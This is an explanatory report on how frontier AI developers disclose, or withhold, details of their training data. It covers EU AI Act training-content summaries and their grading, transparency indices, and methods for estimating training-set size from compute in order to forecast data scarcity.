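# Undisclosed training data in frontier AI models and forecasts of data scarcity

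## What training data is and why little is known about it

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets that ability from training data, an enormous collection of text that people mostly wrote for other reasons, such as news stories, forum threads, manuals, novels and code. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, call them frontier models. Since 2023, most of these companies have published very little about the text they use. Researchers have been trying to forecast when the world's human-written text will run short, but any forecast depends on how much of it the developers already use.

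Before training, software splits the text into tokens, short chunks that average about 0.8 of an English word, so a 1,000-word article is roughly 1,250 tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. The model is a set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. During training, the software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then changes the parameters slightly to make that token more likely next time.

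Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. It grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so a developer on a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. A rule of thumb from 2022 puts the best split at about 20 tokens per parameter. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models from Meta. Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 2,048 specialised processors about 21 days.

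Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour and skills with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets: example instructions with good answers, problems with checkable solutions, and records of which of two answers people preferred. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short document released with the model, lists all these kinds of data for post-training. Pre-training uses far more text, so worries about running out of text are mostly about that stage.

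### From a web page to a training set

AI developers would probably get an amateur mechanic's web page on adjusting bicycle gears, for example, from Common Crawl, a free public archive whose software follows links around the web and saves the pages it finds. The saved file contains menus, adverts and formatting code as well as the mechanic's prose. Text extraction removes everything but the prose.

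Developers then remove duplicates, from repeated lines to whole documents. Other sites may have copied the bicycle page, and the archive may hold several copies of it because its crawls revisit the same addresses month after month. The cleaning software that Touvron and colleagues used on Common Crawl drops repeated lines, and they also discarded any book that shared more than 90% of its content with another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3's developers used fuzzy matching between whole documents, which also catches copies with small changes.

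The page must then pass quality filters, which are cruder than the name suggests. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on a large open dataset, explains that one filter in LLaMA's pipeline uses a simple statistical model of word sequences to score how closely a text resembles Wikipedia. Touvron and colleagues added a classifier trained to tell pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded those that looked like the random ones. They also used C4, a ready-made cleaned version of Common Crawl, which is filtered mostly by rules of thumb such as the presence of punctuation and the number of words and sentences on a page. Our mechanic's advice could be accurate and still fail all of these tests because it is written in chatty fragments.

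If the page is kept, the developer mixes it with text from other sources and chooses the proportions. Filtered Common Crawl made up about 82% of the tokens in GPT-3's training set, but Brown and colleagues gave it only 60% of the training mix. Wikipedia, at 3 billion tokens, was well under 1% of the set but got 3% of the mix. They sampled more often from the sources they judged better, accepting that some text would be repeated slightly too often.

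### Tokens collected, dataset size and tokens seen

Reports about training data often give one number in tokens without making clear what it counts. Suppose a developer collects 1 trillion tokens of web text, and cleaning reduces this to 200 billion. The model then trains on those 200 billion in two passes, processing 400 billion tokens in total. All three figures are correct, but the first is the number of tokens collected, the second is the dataset size, and the third is the number of tokens processed in training. Someone who mistakes the 400 billion for the dataset size will think the developer used twice as much text as it did.

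Real projects are messier, as the two best-documented cases show.

| | Tokens collected | Dataset size | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 trillion | 200 billion | 400 billion |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 32 trillion (Common Crawl only; estimate) | 499 billion | 300 billion |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters (2023) | not stated | about 1.26 trillion (estimate) | 1.4 trillion |

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. They estimated the filtered text at about 400 billion tokens. At the same ratio of bytes to tokens, the raw text would have been about 32 trillion. Their five sources add up to 499 billion tokens, but GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion, including repeats. Training stopped after 0.44 of a pass through the Common Crawl portion, though it went over Wikipedia 3.4 times. Counting each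 token once, the model trained on roughly 240 billion.

Touvron and colleagues give 1.4 trillion both as the size of their training set and as the number of tokens their larger models processed. The two numbers can't be quite the same, because their table lists 2.45 passes over Wikipedia, 1.10 over Common Crawl and only 0.64 over the code from GitHub. Dividing each source's share of the 1.4 trillion by its number of passes and adding the results gives about 1.26 trillion distinct tokens. The 10% gap doesn't matter here, but readers can find it only because the paper lists the passes for each source. Without that table, nobody outside Meta could tell whether a model had seen a large set once or a small set five times.

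### How disclosure narrowed

For a while, tables like this were common. Brown and colleagues listed the token count, weight and number of passes for each of GPT-3's five sources, and reported that a filtering bug had left some test questions in the training set. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, has a similar table that lists, for example, 25.7 billion tokens for one collection of books. But the GPT-3 paper describes two of its sources, Books1 and Books2, only as internet-based collections of books, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI had not released either. Together they hold 67 billion of the dataset's tokens, or about 13%.

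The LLaMA paper, published in February 2023, disclosed more about its data. Touvron and colleagues complained that rival models relied on sources with labels as vague as "Books – 2TB". For LLaMA, they used only public data and gave the share, disk size and number of training passes for each of seven sources. *RedPajama* (2024) describes how outsiders used this list to rebuild the dataset source by source, training their own classifier to stand in for Meta's Wikipedia-reference filter.

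OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) followed a few weeks later. It names two kinds of source, publicly available data and data licensed from third parties, then states that it "contains no further details" about the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It does give a few details elsewhere, for instance that OpenAI deliberately added part of a set of school mathematics problems to the pre-training mix. It does not list the sources or give the total amount of data.

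Developers still disclose little about their training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, names three broad kinds: public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had reduced this to one sentence, which states that the model was "trained on diverse datasets and filtered through our data processing pipeline". Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "a proprietary mix" of public and private material, some of it synthetic (produced by other models). European law now requires a public summary of training content, but OpenAI's summary for Astra gives sizes only in very wide ranges.

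### The reasons for withholding

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, put competition first the day after the launch in an interview with Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build and that many other firms wanted to do the same thing. Asked about the data, he answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason that it withheld the number of parameters.

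The competitive argument for secrecy has some merit, since the rebuilding of LLaMA's dataset shows that an itemised list saves a competitor work. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, argues that the coarser summaries required by European law are different. It says the big developers all pre-train on more or less the same public text, so a proper summary would reveal that similarity but no trade secret. It also suggests that firms may be stalling until enforcement begins. Open Future offers no measurements of the similarity, and developers have disclosed too little for outsiders to compare them easily. Both positions could be partly right, because the names of the sources could be nearly common knowledge while the filters and proportions remain valuable. If so, competition is a good reason to hide the filters and proportions and a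 weaker one to hide the total number of tokens, though even the total would give rivals a hint of how the developer divides its compute between model size and data.

The security argument concerns misuse. Sutskever said that models are becoming potent enough that someone could one day use them to cause great harm quite easily, and that it makes sense not to disclose them as that day approaches. He also conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". His argument applies most directly to releasing a finished model. A list of websites and book collections is not a working system, so anyone extending the argument to data has to explain which details would help an attacker who already has the money and hardware for a training run. OpenAI promised in the report to share more technical detail with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against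 the scientific value of openness.

Critics and journalists give a third reason, legal exposure. Much of the web is under copyright, and by March 2023 artists were already suing makers of image generators over their training data. LLaMA shows how naming a source can create this exposure. Touvron and colleagues listed a dataset called Books3. *The Pile* (2021), the paper on a larger collection that includes it, explains that Books3 derives from a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, which Shawn Presser had made available in 2020. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) describes it as around 200,000 books from pirate sources, most of them less than 20 years old. Anyone who read the LLaMA paper and *The Pile* could trace a Meta model back to pirated books.

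It is unknown whether concern about legal liability influenced OpenAI. Sutskever made his remark about technology when asked directly about legal liability, and he did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. Mollman (2023) raised the same possibility in Fortune, in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, and got no comment from the company. I would not read much into the silence on its own, since a cautious lawyer would advise it whether or not the data was clean. But the incentive to stay silent is clear, and it applies to every developer that trains on the web.

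### Where secrecy meets scarcity

A forecast of data scarcity compares the stock of usable human text with the amount used in the largest training run, and estimates the year when that amount will equal the whole stock (the full-use date). The stock is hard to measure, but researchers can at least sample it, whereas only a few companies know how much text the largest training runs use.

Estimates of undisclosed training data can vary very widely. In the month GPT-4 was released, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated how many tokens it was trained on. Assuming a conventional design and OpenAI's previously published scaling rules, the estimate was about 28 trillion. Assuming instead a design in which only part of the network handles each token, it was about 2 trillion, which the paper judged more realistic.

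If the amount of text in the largest training runs grows by a factor *g* every year, an error by a factor *e* in the estimate of today's amount shifts the forecast date of data scarcity by log *e* / log *g* years. A fourteenfold error shifts it by nearly four years if use doubles every year, and by a little under two if use quadruples. Forecasts are therefore less sensitive to errors about current use than one might expect, provided that the growth rate is right. But the growth rate has to be estimated from the same undisclosed figures. GPT-3 used 300 billion tokens in May 2020 and LLaMA used 1.4 trillion in February 2023, which implies growth of about 1.75 times a year, but this estimate rests on only two models from different companies, the later of which is more than three years old.

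## Reading what developers publish about their training data

Newer figures should come from public summaries of training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires one from any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must fill in. Its three parts are general facts about the model, including the size of its training data; a list of data sources; and an account of how the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal material. The answers must cover every stage from pre-training to post-training. The Commission's web page for the form calls it a "common minimal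 baseline". To protect trade secrets, the form doesn't require the exact mix of sources, so even a perfect summary would not be enough to rebuild a table like the one for GPT-3.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the European market. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and is dated July 2026, although the first of those models went on the market in November 2025. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), also from July, covers Claude Opus 5.

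The Swiss AI Initiative published a summary of the training data for Apertus, its family of open models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) held up this summary as an example for other developers in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Maynard's blog post *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, which compares eleven filings, reports that the Apertus team used only public datasets and did not run its own crawler (software that collects web pages).

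| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro family | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text after cleaning | over 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | no names | Common Crawl, and unnamed sets on GitHub and Hugging Face | full marks from evaluators |
| Websites crawled | types of site | types of site | types of site, and ".com, .org, and .net" | no crawler |
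| User data | from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | from products such as the Gemini apps | from users who opt in or send feedback, and from staff | none |
| Models that produced synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Gemini 3 family and unnamed internal models | no names | none |

### The size boxes

The European Commission gives developers three ranges for reporting the size of their text training data: fewer than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Developers count the data after cleaning and before training, so the reported range should reflect the size of the dataset, not the number of tokens collected or processed during training.

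OpenAI ticked the top box for the size of Astra's training data. If it counted correctly, the training set holds at least 20 times as many tokens as GPT-3's and about eight times as many as the set for the largest LLaMA model. This adds to the public record, but it is only a lower bound, and it covers text of every kind. OpenAI lists synthetic data, source code and data from partners alongside general web content. It could have ticked the same box with 4 trillion tokens that people wrote and 7 trillion that other models generated. Developers may also leave "dynamic" datasets out of the count. So someone forecasting when human text will run out still has no minimum for how much of it the training set contains.

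The top box also holds very different models. Six of the eleven filings that Maynard compared are in it, including those for Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5 and SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face with only 3 billion parameters. For SmolLM3-3B, 10 trillion tokens is more than 3,300 per parameter, over 160 times the 2022 rule of thumb. A developer may reasonably train a small model on this much data, because the model takes little compute to run. The size of a training set is therefore a poor guide to the size of the model, and the box doesn't distinguish a small open model from the largest closed ones.

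The middle box is no better, because its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower one. GPT-3, LLaMA and a model trained on 2 billion tokens would all fall in it.

In another post, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard complains that the form can't distinguish a model with 12 trillion tokens from one with 50 trillion. That gap shifts a forecast by about two years if the largest training sets double every year, and by about one year if they quadruple.

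Developers can give more exact figures. Bria, which makes an image generator, wrote "up to 19.2 billion tokens" in the size field. Maynard also points to a technical report in which the Chinese company Moonshot AI gives a total of about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens for its model Kimi K2.5. He could not find a European summary for that model. For measuring data use, one rough total in a technical report is more helpful than any number of summaries with the top box ticked, though the reader still has to work out whether the total counts distinct tokens or tokens seen.

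### Names of datasets and websites

The European Commission requires developers to name every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for a given medium (text, images, audio or video). Developers measure this share after filtering, and they may not split a dataset to get under the limit. They should link to each large dataset and explain how they chose the parts they used.

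The threshold depends only on size, so it can miss small but important datasets. Under this rule, OpenAI could have left Wikipedia unnamed for GPT-3, even though it gave Wikipedia extra weight in training.

For Astra, OpenAI answered in one sentence that the training data includes text from Common Crawl, and it gave no link. Common Crawl publishes its archive as a series of dated crawls, and OpenAI didn't say which ones it used, so the owner of a web page can't look up whether the page was in the training data. A researcher also can't estimate how much Common Crawl text was used, because one crawl is a small fraction of the whole archive.

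The list appears to be incomplete. OpenAI states that it used public image, audio and video datasets, but it doesn't name any. If no dataset makes up more than 3% of a total, there must be at least 34 of them. So OpenAI either used at least 34 public datasets for each of those media, none larger than 3% of the total, or left out names that it should have given. The same reasoning applies to Google's text datasets. Google named none and wrote only that its public datasets cover sectors such as education, government, law and research.

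Blankvoort and colleagues gave Apertus full marks for the section on public datasets. Because the Apertus team used only public datasets, an outsider with enough storage could in principle download the same sources and count the tokens.

For pages that a developer collects with its own crawler, the European Commission wants the crawler's name, the period of collection and a list of websites. The list should contain the top 10% of all domains, ranked by how much content the developer took from each, in the form "example.com". Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A developer that crawled 5 million domains would need to list 500,000. The Commission suggests supplying the list as a downloadable file.

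None of the three large developers supplied a list of domain names. OpenAI described types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. Anthropic did much the same and added that its sources include top-level domains "such as .com, .org, and .net", which does little to identify them. The form requires a list, and a footnote in the Commission's explanatory notice repeats the requirement. The developers might defend themselves by pointing out that the notice also refers several times to a summary of domain names in "narrative form", but that defence looks weak.

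Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. A proper list of Anthropic's training sources would show whether Reddit was among the sites the company took the most data from.

The collection period can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI gives "approximately March 2013 – May 2026" for Astra and names GPTBot as its only crawler. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either someone else collected the oldest material or the date refers to something other than crawling, such as when the pages first appeared. Google gives no collection period, only a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Anthropic gives a clear range for its crawler, ClaudeBot, from March 2024 to July 2026.

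### Licensed, private, user and synthetic data

Developers have to disclose the least about the data that is hardest for outsiders to see. For licensed data, the European Commission asks only whether developers have any licences and which media they cover, reasoning that rights holders already know about their own contracts. Developers must name private datasets from other third parties only if the names are already public.

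For licensed data, OpenAI added a third box, "Other", instead of ticking "Yes" or "No", and explained that its partnerships may include rights to display content and access to private archives. It wrote that its other private datasets span "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Google was more specific, mentioning educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics. Readers can't tell from either company's answers whether private text was 1% of the training set or half of it.

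Developers are asked whether they trained on user data from the model itself and from their other products. OpenAI answered "No" to the first question, which offers little reassurance because Astra was not yet on the market and few people could have interacted with it. It answered "Yes" to the second and named ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic answered "Yes" to both and mentioned its own employees' use of internal versions.

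The synthetic data field covers training on another model's output, but not using AI to clean or label existing data, such as by captioning photographs. OpenAI named three of its own models as generators and said it also uses specialised models, some from third parties, which it didn't name. The Commission wanted names, but Anthropic listed only kinds of model, such as speech-to-text models. Developers don't have to say how much synthetic text they used. This is a serious gap for forecasts, because a developer that can generate good training text needs less human-written text.

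Developers describe any remaining data in a field for other sources. Anthropic wrote there that part of its training data comes from "acquired physical texts". In a separate privacy notice, it groups physical texts with datasets that it buys, finds openly available or obtains by agreement. Anthropic doesn't say how many physical texts there are. A forecaster who counts only text on the web will miss any printed works that nobody has put online.

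### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin scores the summaries against a checklist described by Blankvoort and colleagues. They broke the form down into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives contact details. An evaluator marks each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the mark by a weight for its importance.

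A transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. A usefulness score, which reflects whether someone could act on the information, combines accessibility and comprehension. Averaging each score across eight sections gives a percentage and a letter grade.

The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much of the training data outsiders can see. Bria's image model earned an A for usefulness partly because Bria trained it only on licensed data, about which the Commission asks little. The lab also can't check whether the answers are true. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI 0% for clarity and 27% for completeness on private datasets, but 100% for correctness, although no outsider knows whether OpenAI's vague description of those datasets is correct. Elsewhere, OpenAI lost marks for correctness over matters such as inexact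 dates. One person scored each summary and a second verified the result, so their lack of disagreement is not strong evidence that two independent evaluators would reach the same grades.

The number of summaries has grown quickly. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four, plus a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled one, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. On 7 August, five days after European regulators gained the power to enforce the rule, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a typical grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Later in the year, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, showed 80 summaries found and 46 thought to be missing.

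The lab's count of missing summaries is a judgement that it calls preliminary. The lab lists Gemini Flash 3.1 Lite as having no summary, but Google names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite among the models that its Gemini 3 Pro summary covers. Whether that model counts as missing seems to depend on whether one document can stand for a whole family. The lab doubts it can, because developers can train models in the same family very differently. Other gaps are clearer. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab could find none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

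Small and open developers do best on AI Accountability Lab's list. The lab gives Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and SmolLM3-3B a B+ for both. Gemini 3 Pro gets a C+ and a C, Astra a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Phi-4 is at the bottom with a D and an F.

In its section on crawled data, AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model 65% for transparency but only 24% for usefulness. GPT-5.5 gets 73% for transparency and also 24% for usefulness. Both companies describe how their crawlers behave, which earns marks, but they leave out the websites crawled. A developer can therefore get a C+ for transparency without publishing the list that site owners most need.

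### Whether later filings are better

In its August assessment, AI Accountability Lab found the same faults in many filings. Most developers that used Common Crawl left out the version, and no developer listed the websites it crawled. Many used noncommittal wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a given measure against illegal content.

Astra's summary came out a month later and has the same faults. Its answers about Common Crawl and crawled websites match those in the July version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) word for word, apart from the model's name. However, OpenAI lists three of its models as sources of synthetic data for Astra and one for GPT-5.5. It also moved the start of the crawling period from about 2018 for GPT-5.5 to March 2013 for Astra, without explanation.

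The cut-off date is more exact than before, but its wording is still odd. OpenAI states that the data includes "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026", which, taken literally, leaves open whether other data was collected later. The lab gives Astra the same grades as GPT-5.5.

The version labels don't help much in tracking such changes. The lab evaluated a GPT-5.5 summary last updated on 26 June, and the file dated 29 July is still labelled "v1". Maynard's table, also from July, records a "Yes" for licensed data in GPT-5.5, while the 29 July file uses the "Other" box, as OpenAI later did for Astra. Either the answer changed between versions or Maynard simplified it, and a reader with only the current file can't tell which.

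Anthropic's grades from the AI Accountability Lab have barely changed. Seven of Anthropic's summaries, from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Fable 5.1, have a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Only Claude Haiku 5.5 scores slightly higher, with a C+ for transparency. Coverage has improved more than quality. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but it has since added filings from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

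### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

For the yearly Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities ask harder questions than the Commission does. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a question about what the company discloses. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

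Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, that did not submit a report. But most companies that appear in both years also scored lower, by 5 points for Anthropic, 6 for Google, 14 for OpenAI and 29 for Meta. The researchers found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose, which the new indicators alone can't explain.

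Twenty of the 100 indicators concern training data. Twelve cover how the company acquired it, three cover processing, and five cover its properties, including total size, the mix of languages and subjects, and whether an outsider could rebuild the dataset. The Commission requires almost no detail about licensed data, but Wan and colleagues ask for the five largest licensed sources and what the company paid for them. They also ask for the five largest sources of user data, human-made data and synthetic data. The answers would show where most of the data came from, though not the exact share of each source. Training data was one of the topics on which companies disclosed least.

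All of these scores predate the European summaries from the largest developers, since Blankvoort and colleagues still couldn't find any in January 2026. The scores reflect what companies published before the form had much effect.

The index also includes a report on each company. Every indicator comes with an example of a satisfactory answer, which the researchers wrote to show what would earn the point. A reader who mistakes an example for the company's own answer will credit the company with a disclosure it never made. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the actual answer on how Anthropic acquires data is a quotation from the company's system card for its Claude 4 models. The quotation lists kinds of source, such as public web pages, data from contractors and data from users who opted in, and gives one date, March 2025, for the public web data.

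## Estimating the size of an undisclosed training set

The European filings give the size of the largest models' training sets only as more than 10 trillion tokens. Anyone who wants a more precise figure has to estimate it, usually from training compute. Outsiders can often guess how many chips a company used and for how long, even when they know nothing about its training text. They can then estimate how much text a developer with that much compute would probably have used.

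### From compute to tokens

To predict the next token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust each parameter during training takes about 4 FLOP more, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a database of AI models that this nonprofit research institute maintains, gives the same rule for language models. If *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens processed, then:

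*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

This equation has two unknowns, *N* and *D*, so solving it requires a second relation between them. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) provides a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that as compute grew, the model that predicted text best had more parameters and more training tokens, in about equal proportion. To check this, they used the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and over four times as many training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

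If *D* = 20 × *N*, then *N* = *D*/20. Putting that into the first equation gives *C* = 6 × (*D*/20) × *D*, or *C* = (6/20) × *D*². Solving for *D* gives the standard formula:

*D* = √(20/6 × *C*)

The token estimate grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute gives twice the tokens. A compute estimate that is ten times too high therefore makes the token estimate only about 3.2 times too high.

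The 2024 update of *Will we run out of data?*, a forecast first published in 2022 by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the approximate compute of both GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Multiplying that by 20/6 and taking the square root gives about 13 trillion tokens, for a model with about 650 billion parameters. A later list from Epoch AI keeps 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra but gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which would put GPT-4 at about 8 trillion tokens.

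The largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although a company could have done a larger one without outsiders knowing. For Grok 4, the formula gives about 41 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters.

### Changing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the developer wants the best model for a fixed training budget. But the developer also pays every time someone uses the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. Many developers therefore overtrain, which means they use more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) explains that multiplying the tokens by √*m* and dividing the parameters by √*m* keeps the compute the same and raises the ratio of tokens to parameters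 by a factor of *m*.

Villalobos and colleagues consider five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters a reasonable choice for a developer. With the same training compute, this multiplies the token count by √5, or about 2.2, and divides the parameter count by the same factor. Grok 4 would then have processed about 91 trillion tokens and would have about 900 billion parameters.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results in three ways, which put the best model for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. On that budget, a 70-billion-parameter model would use about 20 tokens per parameter, but a 40-billion-parameter model would use about 60. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) fits a different law, under which a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 7.7 trillion tokens,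 or 110 per parameter. At that ratio, even a compute-optimal Grok 4 would need about 96 trillion tokens.

The estimate also assumes that all the compute went into pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to need about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. That changed around September 2024, when developers found that extra post-training could greatly improve a model's reasoning. If xAI spent half of Grok 4's compute outside pre-training, the estimate falls from 41 trillion tokens to about 29 trillion.

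These adjustments fit into one formula, where *r* is the number of tokens per parameter and *s* is the share of compute that goes into pre-training:

*D* = √(*r* × *s* × *C* / 6)

For a closed model, outsiders rarely know any of the three inputs.

### Testing the formula on disclosed models

A fair test needs models whose developers publish enough to calculate both compute and tokens. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count towards compute. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives only 37 billion as active for any one token.

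| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens from the formula | Tokens reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 1.0 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 39 | 11 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 3.3 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 2.1 trillion | 17 trillion |

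The formula overestimates the number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on by more than a factor of three, because OpenAI trained the model before anyone had worked out the 20-token rule. For later models, the formula has underestimated the number.

The formula is fairly accurate for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta ran its own scaling experiments and concluded that 405 billion parameters was about the compute-optimal size for its budget. So the estimate is off mainly because Meta's optimal ratio, about 39 tokens per parameter, was higher than the formula assumes.

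*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of recent models, reports that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, but the formula predicts less than a quarter of that. One reason is that Hoffmann and colleagues derived their rule from dense models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it processed 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter overall. Applying the 20-token rule to all the parameters, while counting compute only for the active ones, raises the prediction to about 14 trillion.

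That may be a coincidence. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token, which Arcee AI pre-trained on 17 trillion tokens. The same correction raises the prediction from 2.1 trillion to about 12 trillion, which is still too low. The correction also requires the ratio of total to active parameters, which the makers of closed models seldom publish.

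Deliberate overtraining could explain the rest of the gap. For a sparse model, the published numbers don't show how much of a high ratio comes from sparsity and how much from overtraining to make the model cheap to run. Dense models show that overtraining alone can have a large effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The formula would give less than a ninth of the tokens this model processed.

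These tests are partly circular. The compute figures for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 come from multiplying 6 by their parameter and token counts, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) calculates Trinity Large's compute the same way. The comparison therefore tests the assumed ratio of 20 but not the figure of 6 FLOP.

Llama 2 70B provides a separate check on the factor of 6. Epoch AI calculates the model's training compute as 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP from the parameter and token counts, and as 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the hardware. The two figures agree to within about 10%, so the ratio of tokens to parameters is a much larger source of error.

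### How outsiders estimate compute

Epoch AI's hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the run achieved. For Llama 2 70B, Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours, and Epoch AI assumed 40% of peak, within the 30% to 50% it considers typical for large runs.

The share can be lower for sparse models. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares small test models that divide part of the network into "experts" and use only some of them for each token. The average share was 35.7% for models with one expert and 22.0% for those with 32. Assuming 35.7% for a model whose share is 22.0% would overestimate its compute by about 60% and its token count by about 27%.

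Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, based largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch calls "often vague". If the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, these hours would amount to between 2.7 and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat below the published 5 × 10²⁶. The formula then gives 30 to 38 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion, a small difference compared with the effect of overtraining.

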